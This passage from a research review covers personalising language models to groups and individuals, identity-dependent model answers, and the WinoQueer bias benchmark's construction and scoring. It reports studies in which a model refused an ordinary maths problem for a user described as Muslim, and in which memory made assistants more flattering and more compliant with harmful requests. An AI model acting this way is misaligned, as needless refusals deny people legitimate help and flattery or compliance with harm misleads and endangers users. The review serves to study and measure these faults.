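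In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuned models with Americans' opinions in an April 2020 survey, which asked people to rate 30 people and groups from 0 to 100. They identified Twitter users as Republicans or Democrats by the politicians those users followed, took 4.76 million tweets from each side, all posted before the survey, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "hero" (10.4%) for the Democratic model and "liar" (3.0%) for the Republican model, for which "hero" came third (2.1%).

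For each of the 30 items, both models completed a prompt such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier rated each completion as positive, neutral or negative. Jiang and colleagues then predicted that the party whose model was more positive about an item would rate it higher in the survey.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70% |
| GPT-2, told which party to speak for (best prompt) | 77% |
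| GPT-3 Curie, told which party to speak for (best prompt) | 93% |
| Classifying real tweets that mention the surname or group | 93% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on each party's tweets (best prompt) | 97% |

Fine-tuning a model worked far better than prompting the same model, but it beat the larger GPT-3 and a simple keyword search by only about one item in 30. The result also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt was just the bare name, the fine-tuned models scored only 85%. About two thirds of the completions from the best prompt appeared word for word in the training tweets, so the models worked partly as a way of searching those tweets. The test measured only which party was more favourable, so a model could pass even if its estimate of the difference was far off.

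A year later, *OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) used supervised fine-tuning to train 11 adapters for Llama 2, covering political, regional, age and gender groups. The data came from forums such as AskAGerman, where anyone can ask a question but only members of the group are supposed to answer. Most groups had about 20,000 question-and-answer pairs. When asked about stricter gun laws, the conservative adapter answered "No. I believe in more guns", while the liberal one proposed a national registry. The women's adapter also answered in favor of stricter laws, but it did so as an Australian, which shows how an adapter learns a forum's other characteristics as well as the intended one.

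Haller and colleagues chose between versions mostly by reading the answers, and did not compare them with a survey. Their one automatic test measured the tone of each adapter's text on various subjects. The liberal adapter's text was positive about capitalism in 10% of cases, and the conservative adapter's in 3%. The liberal adapter's text was negative about liberalism in 26% of cases, and the conservative adapter's in 16%. Either the adapters did not reflect their groups' politics very consistently, or tone is a poor measure of those politics.

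SubPOP gives better evidence because it compares a model's full distribution of answers with real respondents' answers. The table shows the error for the best of four prompts and for the fine-tuned model, on survey questions about new topics and on questions from a different polling organisation.

| Model | New topics, best prompt | New topics, fine-tuned | Other pollster, best prompt | Other pollster, fine-tuned |
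|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| All answers equally likely | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| A fresh sample of the respondents | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Fine-tuning the smallest model worked better than prompting one ten times its size. Suh and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned how groups differ or only how Americans answer surveys in general. They named one education level in the prompt and compared the output with the answers of people at another level. Among real people, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. The original model did not reproduce this pattern, but the fine-tuned model did, even though its training data contained only two of the six education levels.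 For age groups absent from the training data, fine-tuning closed 45% of the gap between prompting and the fresh sample, compared with 47% for groups in the training data.

Ziaei's results are less favourable. The study trained models on 100,000 individual answers to the World Values Survey from 12 countries, with a description of about 60 words for each respondent. On six questions kept out of training, DPO raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.7% to 57.9% for Tulu 3, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Giving every respondent the most common answer to each question would score 52.6%, and GPT-4o scored 52.8% with the same descriptions in the prompt. This suggests that the fine-tuned model made some use of the descriptions, while GPT-4o made almost none. However, the fine-tuned model's answers had only half the spread of the real ones. The distance between its predicted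 distributions and the real ones was 0.55, slightly worse than the 0.52 for a pretrained Llama with no survey training.

### Correcting the worst-matched groups

Fine-tuning a model for some groups can change how it represents everyone else. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) measured this effect in three models: Gemma3-12B from Google in the United States, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba in China. They grouped World Values Survey respondents by country, sex, age (four ranges) and education (three levels). Each combination with at least ten respondents became a persona, which gave 63 in total: 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American. They used Slovak respondents in place of Polish ones because the survey's latest wave does not cover Poland.

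The test question was "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. In China the average answer was 2.8, and 52% of people answered 1. The averages were 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States, where 39% answered 10. Each model answered the question 100 times as each persona. The error is the distance between the model's answers and the real ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible gap.

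| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its home country, and Qwen did worst on its own, China. It answered 7 or 8 for most personas, including the Chinese ones. Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona. Bielik adjusted its answers most, but as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it answered 5 about 90% of the time. Among real men in that group, 37% answered 10.

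The researchers then chose the five personas that each model matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They trained one LoRA adapter per model on those personas' answers to survey questions unrelated to religion. A drop in error on the God question would therefore mean that the model had generalized from the groups' views on other subjects. Bielik had 1,180 training examples and Qwen had 1,003, and training took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. They did not fine-tune Gemma because the software they ran it on gave no access to its parameters.

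| Change in error after training | Bielik, trained on five American personas | Qwen, trained on five Chinese personas |
|---|---|---|
| The five target personas | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Chinese personas | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak personas | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other American personas | +6.3% | −13.5% |

All five of Bielik's targets improved, and their average error fell from 0.342 to 0.284. But 20 of the 23 Chinese personas got worse, and their average error rose by 0.077, more than the targets' fell. The worst case was Chinese men over 65 with little education, whose error more than tripled to 0.439. After training, Bielik's five worst-matched personas were all older Chinese people. The average error across all 63 personas rose by about 0.013.

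A developer who looked only at the average effect on the 58 other personas would have missed the harm to Chinese personas. The improvement for Slovaks offset about two fifths of it, leaving an average increase in error of 0.019, which was not statistically significant.

Czolgowski and Iyasele explain the pattern as a general shift, in which the adapter learned to give higher numbers and did so for every persona. This made answers more accurate where people are religious and less accurate where they aren't. The explanation fits Bielik's results well, but the evidence is weaker for their other conclusion, that the adapter learned transferable cultural patterns. They describe Qwen's adapter as pushing answers down, towards Chinese secular views. But in the example they plot, Chinese men over 65 with a medium level of education, the answers move up, and the growing error for nearly all the Chinese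 personas also suggests an upward shift. If so, both adapters raised the answers, although one was trained on data from Americans and the other on data from Chinese people. Bielik may have improved on its targets because they happened to be higher than its original answers.

Training the same model on Slovak answers, or on answers shuffled between groups, would help settle this. The researchers suggest that Qwen failed because it was smaller, or because earlier preference training had discouraged irreligious answers, but they tested neither explanation. They also trained on each persona's most common answer, so the data contained no information about disagreement within a group. The results all come from one question about religion, so the size of these effects could be quite different for other subjects.

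The Chinese personas got worse because the adapter remained active when the model answered for them. A developer could avoid this part of the damage by loading Bielik's adapter only for the five American personas it was trained on and using the original model for everyone else. That would not work for a general model that has to serve everybody at once, which is the kind of model WinoQueer was trying to make fairer.

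### When a description in the prompt is enough

A strong model can do well without training if the prompt names the group. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a pilot in which GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, predicted which groups would give higher answers to 32 survey questions. It got the direction right on 28 questions for differences by employment and 24 for race, but only 12 for ideology, fewer than the 16 expected by chance.

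In SubPOP, some of the largest improvements from fine-tuning were for ideological groups. Fine-tuning cut the smallest model's error for very conservative Americans from 0.208 with a prompt to 0.107, closing 56% of the gap to a fresh sample, compared with 42% for moderates. The two studies used different models and surveys, but both suggest that a label like "conservative" in a prompt is a poor substitute for data on what conservatives think.

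The advantage of fine-tuning also shrinks as models get stronger. On SubPOP's new topics, it was 0.067 for Llama-2-7B and 0.044 for Llama-3-70B, mostly because the larger model did better with prompting alone. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the gap may be even smaller for today's best models.

Any such comparison depends on how much effort the researchers put into the prompt. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, warn that weak baselines can make a new method look better than it is. They describe an attempt to replicate seven papers that reported gains in reasoning from further training. The gains disappeared because the papers had scored the original models too low. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have a similar problem. When they put five example questions with their real answer distributions in the prompt, the model often did no better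 than with a description alone, and they suspect that the required output format partly caused this. However, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, report that prompt changes that help a model match individual respondents can make its overall distribution of answers worse.

A developer can also put real data in the prompt. If a pollster has published only the overall result for a question, the developer can include that result and have the model estimate how each group answered. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), estimates made this way were worth between 44 and 192 real respondents. Estimates made without the overall result and then rescaled to match it were worth nearly as much, between 33 and 169. Either method is easier than fine-tuning if the question has already been polled.

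Fine-tuning makes most sense when a developer has many answers from the groups concerned and wants to predict their answers to questions they haven't been asked. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on three surveys. They measured how often two answers from the same model agreed, and compared this with the rate for two people in the same group. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical rate was within 10% of the human rate for every model and survey. With fewer examples, one model became more repetitive than before training. This comparison measures only how varied the answers were, so a model could match the human rate and still misrepresent the group's opinions.

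Many communities have no such survey data, so developers have only what members have written. The evidence that a model can learn a group's opinions from its writing alone is much weaker. CommunityLM tested this on 30 items, and a keyword search got 28 of them right.

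## Fine-tuning for one person

Orlikowski and colleagues found that members of a group can differ considerably, so a developer may want to adapt a model to one person instead. But one person supplies far less data than a community does. A person's tastes also shift, and each user adds training and storage costs.

Ordinary preference tuning pools everyone's judgements. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model trained this way works like a majority vote. Suppose 70% of people always prefer the longer of two answers and 30% the shorter. The pooled model gives the longer answer a 0.7 probability of being preferred, whoever is asking. This estimate is off by 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority, and the minority's error grows as the majority gets larger.

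### One adapter per user

The most direct approach is to train a separate LoRA adapter for each person. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng et al., 2024) introduces a version of this called OPPU and tests it on LaMP (Salemi, Mysore et al., 2023), a benchmark of seven tasks whose answers depend on the user. Three tasks require a label or rating, such as the number of stars a reviewer gave a product. The other four require a short text, such as a headline in a particular journalist's style.

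OPPU works in three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each task with other people's data, so that it learned what the task required.
2. They froze this shared model and trained a new adapter on one user's history. If the history contained only plain text, such as old tweets, the adapter learned by predicting the next word.
3. To answer that user, a program loads the adapter into the shared model. It can also use retrieval, which means searching the user's history for relevant items and adding them to the prompt.

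Tan and colleagues tested the 100 most active users in each task, whose histories averaged between 56 and 960 items depending on the task. They left out a task based on private emails and used two versions of another. The scores for written text measure how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote.

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval (four items) | Adapter alone | Adapter and retrieval |
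|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice, accuracy | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| News category, accuracy | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Movie tag, accuracy | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Product rating, average error (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| News headline, word overlap | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper title, word overlap | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
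| Tweet paraphrase, word overlap | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

The adapter improved on the unpersonalised model in all seven tasks, but retrieval alone beat the adapter alone in five of them. Some of the gaps are tiny. On the citation test, the adapter got 84 of 123 questions right and retrieval got 85.

Adapters did much worse in a later comparison. Salemi and Zamani's *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) found average improvements of 14.9% from retrieval, 1.1% from per-user adapters and 16.0% from both. Adapters helped more for users with longer histories, which probably explains part of the difference between the studies. In the citation task, Tan and colleagues' users had an average of 318 past items, compared with 91 in LaMP's ordinary version, according to *Matryoshka Pilot* (2024).

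Adapters may work better than retrieval when a user does something new. To simulate a change in behaviour, Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 items in each user's history that were least similar to the current question. Retrieval's accuracy on citations then fell to 62.6%, below the score with no personalisation, while the adapter's stayed at 68.3%. But retrieval still beat the adapter on tweets. The test also doesn't show what happens when someone changes their mind. An adapter trained on old opinions will keep reproducing them until someone retrains it.

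Storage also grows with the number of users. An adapter with 0.5% as many parameters as a seven-billion-parameter model has 35 million parameters, which take up about 70 megabytes at two bytes each. Storing one adapter for each of a million users would take 70 terabytes.

A hypernetwork, a model that generates another model's parameters, removes the need to run training separately for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes one that turns a written profile of the user into an adapter in a single pass. During training, it generates an adapter from a user's earlier activity, and the loss measures how well the adapted model predicts what that user did next. After training on many users, it can generate adapters for users outside its training data. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*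 (2026) applies the idea on the user's device, so the personal data can stay there. Training worked much better when the hypernetwork also learned to imitate a model that had the user's data in its prompt.

### A shared model with a vector for each user

Li and colleagues train one model for everybody and give each user a vector, a list of numbers that the program places in front of the prompt as if it were a few extra words. The vector for user u has two parts:

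e(u) = e₀ + o(u)

Each user's full vector is the sum of e₀, which is shared by everyone and represents common preferences, and o(u), the user's own offset. Training adjusts the model and the vectors together on pairs of answers. The loss is a weighted average of two DPO losses, one computed with the user's full vector and one with e₀ alone, so the model also learns to serve new users. In another version, each user's vector is a weighted mix of 10 or 100 shared vectors, so one user's data also helps the model learn the preferences of users with similar tastes.

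In their first experiments, Li and colleagues used vectors the length of ten tokens. At 4,096 numbers per token, which is typical for a model of that size, this comes to 40,960 numbers per user, compared with 35 million for the adapter above.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues simulated ten people comparing summaries, seven of whom always preferred the longer one and three the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because a reward that always favours shorter text is highest at zero words. The result also shows that a few comparisons can describe a person's preferences badly, since hardly anyone who likes short summaries wants an empty one.

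For a test with real people's data, they used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The participants include samples that match the British and American censuses, and each rating links to a profile of the person who gave it. GPT-4o played each user and compared answers from two models, one with personal vectors and the other an ordinary DPO model that had the same written profiles. The model with personal vectors won 64% of 76 comparisons, or 66% with the mix of 100 vectors.

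These figures probably overstate the benefit. Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. Ten of the twenty test users were new to the model and had only the shared vector, so any gain for them didn't come from their past choices.

### A weighted mix of common preferences

A reward model can also be personal while the language model stays the same for everyone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's tastes combine a small number of common preferences. The reward that user u gives to answer y to prompt x is:

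r(u, x, y) = w₁(u) φ₁(x, y) + w₂(u) φ₂(x, y) + … + w_K(u) φ_K(x, y)

Each φ is a base reward function, shared by all users, that scores one quality of an answer. Each w is the weight this user gives to that quality. The probability that the user prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(u, x, y₁) − r(u, x, y₂)), where σ is the same function as in DPO.

Suppose one base function scores brevity and another formality, and a new user compares ten pairs of answers. In five pairs, the answers differ only by one point of brevity, and she picks the shorter one four times. In the other five, they differ only by one point of formality, and she picks the more formal one twice. The best-fitting weight for brevity satisfies σ(w) = 4/5, so w = 1.39. For formality, σ(w) = 2/5, so w = −0.41. If she then chooses between a short, formal answer and a long, informal one, the difference in reward is 1.39 − 0.41 =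 0.98, and the model predicts a 73% chance that she will pick the short one.

If she had picked the shorter answer three times instead of four, the weight for brevity would have been 0.41 and the prediction 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating each user's weights as exact when they come from so little data. If she had picked the shorter answer all five times, the best-fitting weight would have been infinite, so Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.

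The base functions are also learned from data, so nobody has to name the qualities in advance. The researchers arrange many users' choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, then look for weights and scores that together reproduce the table. GPT-4 labelled the resulting functions afterwards, and its descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal". Using more than six base functions hardly improved performance on PRISM.

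For a new user, the program picks the comparisons whose outcome it is least sure of. In tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. The program can then generate several answers and return the one with the highest reward for this user, without training the language model.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried this with 28 volunteers, each of whom compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is the best evidence here that so little feedback helps real people, though the study was small and the base functions came from simulated users.

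The reward mixture also beat instructions that PRISM participants had written for themselves. Those instructions won 62% of comparisons against unpersonalised answers, while the mixture won 77% after five choices and 80% after ten. However, language models supplied most of the preferences and judged the results, so the results mainly show that the method fits a language model's predictions of what each participant would prefer.

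Other researchers have developed the same structure. *LoRe* (2025) also estimates a new user's preferences from a handful of comparisons, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) does so from a few dozen. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the preferences users share from those on which they differ, so researchers can examine each.

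### Real and simulated users

LaMP scores a model on how well it reproduces what someone wrote or chose, which may not be what that person wants from an assistant. PRISM records what people preferred, but its participants didn't judge the same pairs of answers. A reward mixture needs judgements of the same pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to fill in the missing ones.

*PersonalLLM* (2024) avoids the shortage by simulating users. Each prompt comes with many good answers from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so that people could reasonably disagree about which is best. Zollo and colleagues build the users from existing reward models. They also tried prompting a language model to play people with given traits, but the resulting preferences were only half as diverse. The benchmark tests whether a method can make up for a user's sparse feedback by using feedback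 from similar users. Because the simulated users are built from reward models, the benchmark may make reward mixtures look better than they are.

More recent benchmarks use harder questions. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) tests long answers to personal questions and reports improvements of up to 39% when the model has the user's context. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify which answer suits a particular user. One small model's accuracy was 49% on questions about art and entertainment and 59% on lifestyle, and larger models did not reliably solve the problem.

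### Retrieval and stored memory

Current assistants personalise mainly through stored memory, saving facts and preferences from earlier chats and reusing them in later ones. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), they often just add these to the prompt as a flat list. Everyone can then share one model, and a new or deleted fact takes effect at once, whereas an adapter would need retraining. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* finds no single best technique, because the choice depends on the available data, the computing budget and how much personalisation is needed.

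Adapters and retrieval also seem to be good at different things. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, gave both methods the same histories. Adapters were much better at predicting how 50 amateur authors would continue their stories. In a separate test with 50 invented users, Deng asked about facts that were in a user's history and facts that weren't, and told both systems to report when a fact was missing. When a fact was missing, retrieval reported it 99% of the time and adapters 53%. When the fact was there, adapters recalled it 71% of the time and retrieval 35%.

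The advantage in style disappeared when Deng repeated the test with Llama 3.1. On LaMP's product ratings, the adapters were right 31.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for always guessing the most common rating. Deng attributes the low score to badly formatted answers, since forcing the model to output a digit from 1 to 5 raised accuracy to 100%. No method should predict people's tastes perfectly, so the 100% suggests a problem with the test.

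Storing memories about a user can also cause problems. In *OP-Bench* (2026), models gave more attention to stored memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. They also became more flattering and gave more similar answers to related questions. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested seven models and found that dividing memories by subject, instead of listing them together, reduced the use of irrelevant ones.

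Harmless memories can also make a model easier to misuse. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most categories, assistants with memory complied with more harmful requests than those without it. Safety fell most in systems that stored detailed episodes and least in one that kept more abstract notes. Personalisation can also make a model less accurate. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes personalised models that repeat a user's misconceptions, and introduces a benchmark that tests factual and personal questions together.

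### Answers that change with the user's identity

A model's memory may also record that a user is, say, Muslim, disabled or gay. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) tested the effect of such information by adding "I am" and one of 31 identities to the instructions. They measured the model's accuracy on general knowledge, mathematics and programming questions, and its safety as the share of harmful requests it did not answer. In one case, a model told that the user was Muslim refused a school maths problem about renovating and selling a house, on the grounds that this encouraged unethical business practices.

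Their bias score is the typical distance between a model's result for one identity and its average over all of them:

PB = √(average of ‖f(u) − μ‖²)

Here f(u) is the pair of accuracy and safety scores for identity u, and μ is the average pair. The score was between 1.6 and 4.8 percentage points for the open models. Random variation also raises the score, so a small score doesn't prove bias. With no identity given, GPT-3.5 got 69.6% of general-knowledge questions right, give or take 2.4 points. Its results for 12 of the 31 identities fell outside that range. Naming an identity usually lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy and raised GPT-4o's.

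The results for LGBTQ+ users were mixed. Among the sexual orientations, GPT-3.5 had some of its lowest accuracy when the user was described as straight. Describing the user as non-binary tended to reduce safety scores across models, but the harmful requests included asking for a dirty joke, so a lower score could partly mean fewer needless refusals. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it told Llama 3.1 8B to tailor its answers to the user's background, the model's safety score was 62% for Hispanic users and 85% for Caucasian users.

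Telling the model that its reasoning and safety should not depend on identity cut the bias score from 3.53 to 1.84, although such instructions often lowered accuracy. Preference tuning with DPO helped less, reducing another model's score from 3.60 to 3.27, or to 3.17 when the training prompts included user identities.

These models are now several generations old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 often gave different answers to Black and white users, and to women and men. In some applications, the answers differed on over half the questions. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) cites work in which models were less accurate for users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. It also cites evidence that models often misclassify reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs as abuse, even when told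 that the writer belongs to the group.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on LGBTQ+ users. The researchers put 50 real mental-health questions to ChatGPT 5.3, first as written and then with an opening such as "I identify as straight" or "I am a lesbian". They ran every version three times and counted a behaviour as present if it appeared in any of the three runs.

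| Behaviour, out of 50 questions | No stated identity | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the user's identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Focused on identity unnecessarily | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Treated the user in a discriminatory way | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gave an incomplete answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refused to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The practical advice was mostly similar in all three versions. The gap in the first row is not necessarily a fault, because someone who mentions that she is a lesbian may want the answer to reflect that, and people rarely mention that they are straight. The nine cases of unnecessary focus are more worrying. For example, a gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh was told that gay men often use humour as a shield against judgement, although nothing in his question suggested this.

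In one case, ChatGPT wrongly replied to a woman as though she had been asking about being bisexual. She had asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop, and had given no sexual orientation. Callihoo and colleagues treat this as an invention by the model. They used the ordinary app and opened a new chat each time, but a new chat doesn't clear stored memory. If memory was on, the detail could have come from an earlier conversation.

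## How WinoQueer was built and how it scores a model

### The 2022 pilot

In the pilot study for WinoQueer, Felkner and colleagues compared sentences about straight couples with sentences about queer ones, such as "James held hands with her" with "James held hands with him", and "He is divorcing her" with "She is divorcing her". They made these sentences by filling three templates with combinations of pronouns or gendered names. Other sentences described people using 20 adjectives, five each that the researchers classed as masculine, feminine, positive and negative. This first version of WinoQueer contained no stereotypes reported by LGBTQ+ people.

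The score was the percentage of pairs in which a model assigned the straight sentence a higher probability. It measures whether a model treats straight couples as the norm, which is a kind of bias, but not whether it has learned anything hostile. Most couples in ordinary text are straight, so a model could score well above 50% just by reflecting how often each kind of couple appears.

The sentences also contain little information about the identities of the people in them. In one, Jennifer holds hands with Mary, but she could be lesbian, bisexual or trans. A bisexual woman holding hands with a man would count as straight. The researchers had criticised an earlier benchmark for sorting people into "gay" and "not gay", and their own couple sentences did nearly the same. They planned to replace these sentences with stereotypes about particular identities, collected through either crowdsourcing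 or a community survey, and chose the survey.

### The survey

For the 2023 version, Felkner and colleagues recruited people through university mailing lists, LGBTQ+ groups on Slack and Discord, and social media. Any English-speaking adult who identified as LGBTQ+ could take part, and 295 did. One question was "What general anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes or biases have harmed you?" Other questions asked the same about the respondent's gender identity, sexual or romantic orientation, and the combination of the two. People answered in their own words.

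The definition of harm was deliberately broad, including emotional discomfort, violence, discrimination, bullying, financial loss and missed opportunities. A stereotype could therefore enter the benchmark because of a tiresome joke or an assault, and the score gives it the same weight either way. When Beuk and Spanakis later asked Dutch LGBTQ+ people to rate the stereotypes, most were rated "fairly offensive", but "are survivors" was rated not offensive at all. They point out that even an inoffensive stereotype can harm people by imposing a story on them.

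Of the 185 respondents who gave their age, 79% were under 30 and only three were 50 or older. About three quarters of those who named a country lived in the United States. Among the 228 who gave their race or ethnicity, 47% were white, 22% Asian, 11% Hispanic or Latino and 2% Black, or about five people. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that the survey under-represented Black, Hispanic and Native American people compared with the US population, as well as older people and people from the Global South. The survey excluded anyone who was under 18 or didn't speak English.

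These gaps probably affected which stereotypes people reported. Someone who came out in the 1980s might have written more about HIV, for example. Some groups also had few respondents. Only about 25 people described themselves as lesbian, so what the benchmark tests about lesbians depends largely on their answers.

Later surveys suggest that many of the stereotypes are familiar elsewhere. Beuk and Spanakis translated them into Dutch and asked 43 LGBTQ+ people whether they recognised them from Dutch society. Between six and nine people judged each stereotype, and 145 of the 171 met the low threshold of being recognised by at least 30% of those with a definite opinion.

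For *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) surveyed 103 German-speaking queer people, who described 430 experiences. The most common was being told that their identity was a phase or that they were confused (27 mentions), followed by the claim that they were seeking attention or following a trend (20). About 26% of the resulting test items concern non-binary identities, compared with 4% in WinoQueer. The difference comes partly from who answered and partly from how WinoQueer turns answers into sentences.

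### From answers to sentence pairs

Felkner and colleagues sorted the survey answers by identity group, read all of them and picked out the main stereotypes people had faced. They rewrote each stereotype as a predicate, a phrase such as "are abnormal" or "have family issues" that fits into a sentence about any group. They report 182 different predicates, but Beuk and Spanakis count 177.

This step decided what the benchmark would test, and it depended on the researchers' judgement. They give no minimum number of people who had to report a stereotype, and no measure of how often two readers would have extracted the same predicates. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which describes a Spanish and a Catalan bias test, instead kept a stereotype only if it appeared in at least three survey answers, or in two if at least one of those respondents had been affected by it. Such a rule removes eccentric answers,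 but it could also remove real stereotypes about small groups, because few people are in a position to report them.

The researchers then generated sentences from four kinds of parts:

- 11 templates, some about a whole group and some about one person
- 60 first names (20 male, 20 female and 20 nonbinary or unisex), plus "he", "she" and "they"
- nine identity groups
- the 182 predicates

WinoQueer pairs each sentence with a copy that replaces the LGBTQ+ label with a majority one. For example, "LGBTQ people are sinful" is paired with "Heterosexual people are sinful". The accusation is the same in both, so the benchmark tests whether the model assigns it a higher probability for one group than the other.

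The table shows the pairing rules, with Morch and Braun's count of the pairs for each group.

| Identity group | Names and pronouns | Majority labels | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ | All | Straight, heterosexual, cis, cisgender | 11,568 | 25.4% |
| Queer | All | Straight, heterosexual, cis, cisgender | 8,640 | 19.0% |
| Bisexual | All | Straight, heterosexual | 6,048 | 13.3% |
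| Gay | Male and nonbinary names, he, they | Straight, heterosexual | 5,406 | 11.9% |
| Transgender | All | Cis, cisgender | 4,168 | 9.2% |
| Asexual | All | Straight, heterosexual | 3,592 | 7.9% |
| Pansexual | All | Straight, heterosexual | 2,448 | 5.4% |
| Lesbian | Female and nonbinary names, she, they | Straight, heterosexual | 1,938 | 4.3% |
| Nonbinary | Nonbinary names, they | Cis, cisgender | 1,732 | 3.8% |
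| Total | | | 45,540 | 100% |

WinoQueer has far fewer sentences than the more than one million that every combination of its parts would give, because a predicate appears only with the groups it was reported about and templates about a whole group don't need a name.

The rules give some groups far more weight than others. In a template that needs a name or pronoun, one predicate produces 252 pairs for "queer" (63 names and pronouns times four majority labels) and 42 for "nonbinary" (21 names and pronouns times two labels). A single stereotype about queer people can therefore count six times as much as one about nonbinary people. The two umbrella terms, "LGBTQ" and "queer", account for 44% of all pairs, so they strongly influence the overall score. For the Dutch version, Beuk and Spanakis also report an average that gives every identity equal weight.

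Some of the labels fit their groups imperfectly. "Cis" isn't really the opposite of "LGBTQ", since many gay people are cis. The benchmark uses "gay" only for gay men, although many women call themselves gay. Felkner and colleagues chose this meaning so that the test could cover stereotypes about queer men as well as lesbians.

Other people don't appear in the benchmark. The names come mostly from the US census and are typical of middle-aged white Americans. The pilot included the pronouns "ey", "zie" and "sie", but the 2023 version has only "he", "she" and "they". *PRIDE* (2025) extended the vocabulary with terms such as "demisexual", "genderfluid" and "intersex", and with short forms that people use among themselves, such as "enby" for non-binary and "ace" for asexual.

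### Scoring a pair

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) introduced the rule of scoring only the words that both sentences share, so that a sentence about John doesn't score higher than one about Shaniqua just because John is the more common name.

For a masked model, the score is the pseudo-log-likelihood of the shared words alone:

score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all other words in S)

Here S is the sentence, each uᵢ is a shared word, and the sum runs over all the shared words. The published formula also multiplies the sum by 100, which doesn't change which sentence scores higher. In "Daniel is gay and confused", a program hides "Daniel", "is", "and" and "confused" one at a time, but never "gay". Sometimes grammar requires a second change, as when "Jessica is a lesbian" becomes "Jessica is straight". The score then omits "a" as well as the label.

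Nangia and colleagues tested only masked models, because they knew of no practical way to estimate the same quantity for autoregressive ones. Felkner and colleagues introduced a simpler formula for those models, which uses only the preceding words:

score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all words before uᵢ in S)

They also put the model's start-of-text marker in front of each sentence, so that the first word has something before it.

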